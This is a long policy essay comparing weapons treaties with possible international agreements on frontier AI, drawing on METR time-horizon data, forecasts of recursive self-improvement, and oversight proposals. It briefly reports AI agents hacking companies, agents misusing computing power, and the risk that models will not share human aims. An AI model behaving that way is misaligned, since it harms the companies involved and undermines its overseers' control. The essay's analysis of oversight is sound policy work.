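Restraint among non-members would be the best sign that the treaty has wider influence. About 35 countries are outside the treaty, and the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names four of them as confirmed recent users of antipersonnel mines: Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea. It also lists armed groups in 12 countries. Most of the other non-members were not fighting a war, so they may have given up nothing by not using mines.

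The United States is a better test because it has fought several wars. It never joined the Ottawa treaty, but it hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, and for years its own policy restricted them. In November 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine, and in 2025 the Trump administration reversed earlier limits. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that researchers found visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026. They identified antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, and the White House declined to comment. The treaty seems to have influenced American behaviour for a long time without binding it, and a change of government was enough to weaken that influence.

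The cluster munitions convention shows the same division between members and non-members. In 2023, its members finished destroying their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million small bombs. Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023.

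### Why are states leaving?

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention. It and four other countries that border Russia then became the first to leave the landmine treaty. Withdrawal from either treaty takes effect six months after a government gives notice.

| State | Treaty | Notice given | Withdrawal in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
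| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Membership of the landmine treaty fell from 166 to 162, as the five left and Lebanon joined. The number of mines may change much more than the membership. Poland wants almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, according to The National. That is more than a quarter of the stockpiled mines that members have destroyed since the 1990s. Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining in 2012.

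The five governments cite the threat from Russia, which is not a party to the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts that mines will help them much. She told reporters that governments wanted to show their people they were doing something, and asked how mines could protect anyone from drones. Mines can't stop drones, but they can slow soldiers and vehicles crossing a long border, which is mainly what the five armies want. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay in the treaty, so sharing that border did not force the others to leave.

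The withdrawals show that the value a government places on a weapon still matters after it signs a treaty. These states gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and wanted them back when it seemed possible. They could return to a weapon with known suppliers and uses. A state that left the laser protocol would have to develop a weapon that no army has learned to fight with. That difficulty may be the main practical advantage of an early ban.

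Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty in the same way, because if a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful because members accept the ban under all circumstances. Ukraine remains a party and, according to the campaign's 2026 report, is making and using antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones and others that it drops from drones.

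## Does frontier AI pose the same timing problem?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, poses a worse timing problem than autonomous weapons if it keeps improving at its recent pace. Forecasters disagree about whether it will. Some expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while critics argue that such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. An agreement on frontier AI would need fewer parties than one on drones, because only a few companies can build the models. But those companies and their governments expect much more from the technology, so they would give up more by holding back.

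### How fast are the models improving?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff pay professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record their times. They then run each model six times on every task and fit a curve of its success rate against the human times. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

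The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Success rates also vary widely among tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. METR's first paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated about seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

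Several recent estimates put the doubling time of AI time horizons close to four months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated 4 to 4.5 months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, also gives four. They all rely on METR's data, so they don't confirm one another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for errors in the human task times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

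In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how far the model's ability exceeds what it requires. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee.

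METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, published on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the models did worse on judgement than on coding. For example, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

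Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group METR timed was too small and unusual. He thinks the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its original tasks were self-contained and a computer could score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

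Drawing on records of OpenAI's own research, *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a METR-style curve to these numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points for each month, but it suggests that the horizon for real research is several times shorter than the one on METR's tasks and is growing at a fairly similar rate.

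Ramez Naam, a technology writer, draws a more sceptical conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. A company needs at least 80% reliability to leave an agent unsupervised, so his measure may be the better guide to when AI can replace researchers.

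### How much do forecasters disagree?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs, is near the fast end of the range of forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that all the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, saw only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

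They changed their minds mainly because of a study at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The METR staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

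If AI is speeding up AI research, each new model helps build the next one sooner, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This would shorten the doubling time, so forecasts that assume a steady trend would underestimate later progress. METR found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also relied on tests that are easy to score, which may exaggerate the improvement. Under the AI Futures model, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance, so either something surprising happened or the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues lean towards thinking the model was wrong but could not settle on what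 the mistake was. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Their forecasts also depend on judgements that METR's data can't settle. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or whether any finite one does.

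Others who take the risks seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to building one by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls many premises of the short-timelines argument "hotly contested".

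Naam disagrees more with AI Futures. He argues that its forecasts badly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap between the forecasts and the companies' own data is widening every month. But his data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released equally detailed figures, so they don't directly test the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

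The Geneva experts' new mandate runs to the end of 2028, by which time AI Futures expects companies to have automated their research. If Naam is right, governments may have much longer.

### How much could change during a negotiation?

If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a *t*-month negotiation. The table shows this factor for the 14 months of the Ottawa landmine process and the two years of the Geneva experts' new mandate.

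| Doubling time | Growth in 14 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | about 28 times | about 300 times |
| 4 months | 3.5 doublings, about 11 times | 6 doublings, 64 times |
| 7 months | 2 doublings, 4 times | 3.4 doublings, about 11 times |

At the slower rate, the two-year mandate would therefore see about as much growth as the Ottawa process would at the faster one.

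A rule that names a level of capability could quickly go out of date. Suppose negotiators start when the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, and agree that governments must inspect any model that reaches 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, companies would pass that limit after seven months, halfway through a negotiation as short as Ottawa's. If it doubles every seven months, they would pass it after a year. Negotiators could avoid the problem with a rule that applies at any level of capability, such as a duty to admit inspectors.

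These figures are too uncertain to be a forecast. If the doubling time is 10% shorter or longer than four months, the two-year figure of 64 becomes about 102 or 44. The starting point is even less certain. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or nearly 15 months of growth at the four-month rate. Growth could also speed up if AI accelerates research, or slow down if companies run short of data, chips or ideas.

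A horizon 64 times longer doesn't make a model 64 times as useful or dangerous. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks, on tasks like METR's. The horizon of about two hours estimated from OpenAI's own research would grow to only three or four working weeks. A treaty might be urgent in both cases, but the 19-week horizon would leave much less work that only people could do.

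### How do the two technologies compare?

The pace of improvement is only one of the conditions that affect a treaty. In several other ways, frontier AI looks easier to regulate than drones.

| | AI-guided drones | Frontier AI | Effect on a frontier AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can build it | Over 200 companies in Ukraine alone | A handful of companies, mostly American or Chinese | Helps |
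| Cost of entry | A module for tens or hundreds of dollars | Data centres that cost billions | Helps until someone steals or copies a model |
| Visibility to inspectors | A software setting, hard to prove even from wreckage | Large buildings, but the work inside is hidden | Helps in part |
| Wartime need | Jamming creates an urgent need | No army at the front depends on the next model | Helps for now |
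| Definition | Dispute over what "select" means | Dispute over which capabilities matter and how to test them | Hinders |
| Military use | The whole subject of the talks | One use among many, and easy to exempt | Makes it easier to sign but weaker |

Cheap drones spread well beyond armies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. No cartel can train a frontier model, and even using one heavily is expensive. At list prices, a researcher in the top tenth of users at OpenAI used at least $23,000 worth of AI in a day in October 2026, enough to buy 230 Ukrainian guidance modules at $100 each.

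This advantage depends on the models staying with their builders. Training one requires a huge data centre, but a thief who copies the finished model needs far less equipment to run it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A treaty among the few builders would therefore have to require good security as well as restraint.

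**Visibility.** Inspectors could identify a large data centre by its buildings and power lines, but they could not tell from outside whether it was training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest existing example of an inspection from within. It took 11 weeks and required the company's consent, and the company decided which evidence the public could see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that its rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models.

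**Definition.** The simplest rule would limit the computing power that goes into a model, since inspectors can count chips. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. A limit on computing power would still slow companies down, because their experiments need chips, but it might not show when AI research had begun to speed itself up.

A limit based on capability is hard to apply even when a company writes it for itself. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had not reached that point. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research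 but said it was hard to tell by how much. The range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times, so either Anthropic or Cotra could be right. States would have more reason than a company to exploit that uncertainty.

Ukraine and Russia adopted terminal guidance because their drones were failing without it. Frontier AI developers are under commercial pressure, which governments can more easily restrain in peacetime, but war could change that. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI because armies test new systems in them and others copy what works. They are more confident about the direction of this effect than its size.

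Governments can make a rule on frontier AI easier to accept by exempting their armed forces, as the European Union did in its AI Act. The Geneva talks don't have this option because they cover only military use. But the exemption is risky for general-purpose models, because a defence ministry could use it to train a model as capable as the civilian ones a treaty restricted, and a rival would have to assume that it had done so.

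The comparison with older treaties is therefore mixed. Like nuclear weapons in orbit, frontier AI has few possible builders, but no government has a substitute for the most capable AI. It also has far more potential military value than the weapons whose bans have lasted.

### Would talks on frontier AI fail for the same reasons?

The answer depends on what one thinks went wrong in Geneva.

One view is that treaties are too slow, so governments should rely on domestic law and company commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to this view in practice, though one can favour both without thinking treaties hopeless. His second essay on pacing AI development, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI #197*, sets out five things that legislation should include and steps Anthropic has taken unilaterally. OpenAI also wants a law requiring companies to track and publish signs that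 AI is speeding up its own development.

A parliament can act without Russia's consent, and a company can change its own rules in a day. But domestic law can be slow too. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. In the meantime, companies decide which auditors to let in.

Anthropic's threshold is an early test of company commitments. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its AI harder to steal and to start monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. If Cotra's reading is right, those measures are due now, only three months after Anthropic said it was still below the threshold. Even if a company keeps all its promises, they don't bind its competitors, and no national law binds laboratories in other countries. Lifland and colleagues therefore want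 an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

World Politics Review blamed the forum, arguing that campaigners had waited too long to leave the Convention. The speed of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties supports this view.

Frontier AI needs a different kind of forum from the one used for landmines. Countries that joined the landmine treaty cleared mines even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. If 100 governments without a frontier developer banned the most dangerous AI models, they could refuse to buy them but could not stop companies elsewhere from training them. This suggests a small group that includes the United States and China, much like the two governments that settled the Outer Space Treaty.

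**If the incentives were at fault**, any forum will fail while rivals expect an advantage from going ahead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, makes this case with game theory. In a simple example, two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A government that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing always earns one point more, whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3. Dasdan argues that many players and weak enforcement make this outcome harder to avoid, and that the problem is worse for AI than for nuclear weapons.

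His evidence includes the drone war, in which Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks. This is weak support for his conclusion, because people steered nearly all of those drones and nobody in Geneva had proposed to limit weapons of that kind. The growth shows how strongly war drives the adoption of a useful weapon, but it doesn't show that states broke or abandoned a restraint they had considered. He also lists low entry barriers among AI's problems, but while barriers are low for copying a model, they are not low for building a new one at the frontier.

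The theory is more convincing about what could sustain an agreement. Rivals can cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for a long time and can see what the other is doing, because each can then punish cheating. Short timelines undermine the first condition, because a government that expects to win a decisive advantage within a year has little to fear from later retaliation. Inspections would help with the second, although METR's experience suggests that inspectors would need better access than companies have allowed so far.

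The incentives can change, as they did for the United States over blinding lasers. In the example above, suppose a government came to believe that its own racing added a risk of a disaster in which it would lose 2 points. Racing would then bring it 2 points instead of 3 if its rival held back, and −1 instead of 0 if its rival raced, so it would do better to stop whatever its rival did. Lifland and colleagues believe the danger is real, because companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims. Governments would also have to be convinced, but Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful for judging how close such a system is.

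## Which kinds of agreement on frontier AI could be ready in time?

Voluntary pledges, domestic laws and a narrow deal between the United States and China could all take effect by about the end of 2027. A broader treaty would probably take until 2029, even if it moved as quickly as the faster precedents. That delay matters a great deal if AI Futures is right that companies will automate AI research in 2027, but much less if Naam is right.

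Governments have limited other technologies through five kinds of agreement, each of which would change a different part of the process that stalled in Geneva. The main efforts on frontier AI already follow at least one of them.

| Effort | Date | Design | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for AI red lines | September 2025 | Thresholds agreed in advance | No agreement, a month before the deadline |
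| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | November 2025 | Deal between a few states | A proposal by researchers |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 2026 | Verification tools first | A request to the US government, with over 1,200 signatories |
| Amodei's proposal | September 2026 | Domestic rules first, wider deals later | Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic |
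| US–China AI dialogue | September 2026 | Deal between a few states | The presidents have met; no written text on military AI |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary pledges | Six companies have signed; no legal force |
| UN framework on AI risk | November 2026 | Framework with later rules | A call for talks |

### A deal between the few states that matter

The fastest precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun formal talks on ending nuclear tests in October 1958, but they could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would allow three at most. The governments avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. They met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled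 a text ten days later that banned only tests in the air, under water and in space, which each government could detect from a distance. The treaty came into force on 10 October, 87 days after the Moscow talks began.

Other countries could join the treaty but had no part in writing it, so none of them could delay it. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and kept testing in the air until 1980. The three founders also gave themselves a veto over amendments. When other members held a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States and Britain refused to agree.

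The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, has published a full draft treaty on AI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check compliance. The team concedes that the treaty would sacrifice some beneficial AI, give up the American lead, put secrets at risk during inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. But it thinks a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse.

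The United States and China are attempting much less. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said the next exchange would be by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text that calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and a Chinese one that calls it "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

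Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, a meeting The Korea Times had expected to count as the promised exchange. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in two ways. He said that humans must always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" may begin without a human.

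The second version would exclude nearly all the weapons under discussion in Geneva, because an attack by one drone on one truck is not a major military operation. The first would cover them all, as well as Israel's target-recommendation software. Nobody can settle which version the presidents meant, because the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to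 use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing.

Agreement is difficult because the United States and China both want to win. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told reporters "whoever wins SI wins", and Washington tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But the United States and the Soviet Union were also racing when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and they carried out most of their nuclear tests after it, underground. They agreed because both wanted less radioactive fallout and neither had to give up its weapons programme. The United States and China could make a similar deal on incident warnings or on testing models for a few dangerous abilities. Such a deal might come quickly but do little to slow the race.

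Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons in a small group would have avoided objections from uninvolved countries, but not from Russia, because a deal without Russia would have meant little. Frontier AI is easier in this respect because Russia has no leading developer, so an agreement could matter without it.

### A framework that members can tighten

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation, which did little by itself to protect the ozone layer. Governments added binding limits two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s.

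The protocol's most useful feature is its adjustment procedure. If members want stricter limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, they first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries and most of the others. The new limit binds every member after about six months, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

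In June 1990, a meeting in London adopted both an adjustment and an amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The adjustment, which replaced a planned 50% cut in CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000, took effect eight months later, in March 1991. The amendment, which added other chemicals, took 25 months to take effect. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow about fourfold in eight months and more than seventyfold in 25.

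A framework alone would not have changed the outcome in Geneva, because the Convention is already a framework and any member can block a new protocol. If the members had adopted a weak protocol on autonomous weapons in 2021 with Montreal's voting rule, two-thirds of the protocol's members could have tightened it in 2026 over Russia's objection. Russia might well have foreseen this and refused to join, or blocked the voting rule at the start. In practice, Montreal's members have always adjusted their limits by consensus, but an objector gains less by holding out if the others can outvote it.

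The ozone treaty's members also gave other countries reasons to join. They stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and from 1990 they paid developing countries to switch to substitutes. Leaders discussed similar incentives for AI at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Participants also wanted regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

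At the summit, Guterres called for a UN framework on AI risk with independent oversight. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he asked states to develop it within a year, while dpa-AFX quotes him asking them to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to push for it. The framework also needs US support, but in September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

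CFCs were easier to agree on than AI because chemical companies could sell substitutes and no army expected CFCs to give it an advantage in war. Governments lack clear evidence for the worst AI risks, but their evidence on CFCs was also incomplete when they adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the expedition that tied it firmly to CFCs announced its results two weeks after the protocol was adopted. Governments acted on a plausible theory and tightened the limits as the evidence improved.

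The procedure works well only if the treaty limits the right thing. Members of an AI treaty could quickly lower a cap on computing power, but that would help less if AI research sped up for other reasons, as METR believes it did at Anthropic. They would then need to amend the treaty to limit something else, and wait for ratifications again.

### Commitments that start at a threshold

Governments could agree now on what they will do once AI reaches a measured level of capability. This approach suits a subject on which forecasters disagree. A government that expects the threshold to be 20 years away gives up very little by signing, and one that expects it sooner will have a rule ready if it is right.

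Researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of agreement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) sets out four safeguards for companies whose AI agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. One is to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies.

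The best-known call for global limits came in September 2025, when more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. A year later Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking governments to agree on such lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*), and he also wanted independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). States will almost certainly miss the end-of-2026 deadline, since Guterres was asking them to start work on a framework in late November.

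The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how an automatic trigger can keep a veto from blocking sanctions. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any member of the deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so vetoing that vote would let them return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later although Russia and China objected.

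The same case shows that years can pass between a clear measurement and a response to it. Inspectors confirmed on 1 July 2019 that Iran had passed the deal's limit of 300 kg of enriched uranium, a year after the United States left the deal. The UN sanctions returned more than six years later, because a government had to decide to trigger them.

In Geneva, states could have agreed in 2021 to open treaty negotiations automatically once an autonomous weapon was confirmed to have killed a civilian, unless every party chose to wait. Russia could not then have stopped the negotiations by objecting in 2026. But it could have disputed that the threshold had been met, since even the Zaporizhzhia strike would be hard to prove to a hostile government. A threshold based on the number of weapons in service or on manufacturers' sales might have worked better.

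Measuring AI is no easier, as the dispute over Anthropic's own threshold shows. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic ranges from below to above twice the earlier pace. A treaty that took effect only when inspectors were confident that a company had more than doubled its pace would not yet apply to Anthropic, but one that took effect as soon as they could not rule this out would already apply. The standard of proof would therefore matter as much as the threshold, and companies that control the evidence would have an incentive to keep the estimate uncertain.

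Governments can limit the damage from a wrongly set threshold by attaching mild duties to a low threshold and severe duties to a high one. A company that crosses the first might have to admit inspectors, and a company that crosses the second might have to stop training. A false alarm at the low threshold would lead to a few months of inspections. With only a high threshold, governments might act too late to help.

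### Verification tools before the treaty

The nuclear powers took another 33 years to agree on a text that covered the underground tests they had left out in 1963. Scientists did much of the work in between. In 1976 governments set up a group of seismologists in Geneva to design a worldwide network that could tell explosions from earthquakes. The group ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994. India blocked consensus in Geneva, but the General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996.

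That treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The network operates anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Verification tools can therefore be useful even if the treaty they were designed for is stalled.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter follows this design for AI. When it appeared on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI progress, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*,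 so even someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary can support the letter. That may be why OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if nobody lays the groundwork, governments will be unable to coordinate later or will have to use much worse methods.

The first step Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) would provide one such tool. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down,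 Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Giving an evaluator full access works well when a country checks a company under its own law, but China and the United States are unlikely to give each other's officials that access to their laboratories. Rivals need ways to check whether the other side is obeying a limit without learning how its models work. Inspectors might count the chips at a data centre and read sealed meters that record how heavily the chips are used. Scientists working on the nuclear test ban had an advantage, because a seismometer in Norway could detect a Soviet explosion without anyone visiting the site.

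Technical work can also become an excuse for delay. The seismologists worked for almost 18 years before treaty negotiations opened, and the superpowers tested hundreds more bombs in that time. In Geneva, too, governments that did not want a treaty were happy to keep experts talking. But the seismologists did not cause the delay, and once the Cold War ended and the politics changed, negotiators could draw on a network design the seismologists had already tested.

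This design would not have avoided the Geneva outcome. Russia objected to new restrictions, and better verification would not have removed that objection.

### Domestic law and pledges first

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before the Vienna Convention. The ban gave American manufacturers, who had opposed regulation, a reason to support a treaty that would put foreign competitors under the same rules. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out in favour of international limits. The ban did not solve the problem by itself, because other uses of CFCs and production in other countries kept growing.

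Amodei hopes to follow a similar path. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five elements for an American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. He would coordinate with other democracies and negotiate with China while keeping chip export controls. He writes that some coordination between companies would need the government's help because it is legally difficult. Competition law is a likely obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel.

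American states have moved first. California adopted a frontier AI law in September 2025. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws described recent incidents of AI agents hacking companies as a "warning shot".

The federal government has chosen pledges instead. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains four layers of control, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

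- The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It acknowledges that writing these steps into law may make sense later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that, for now, the government does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. So two companies could pass an audit while meeting very different standards. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models.

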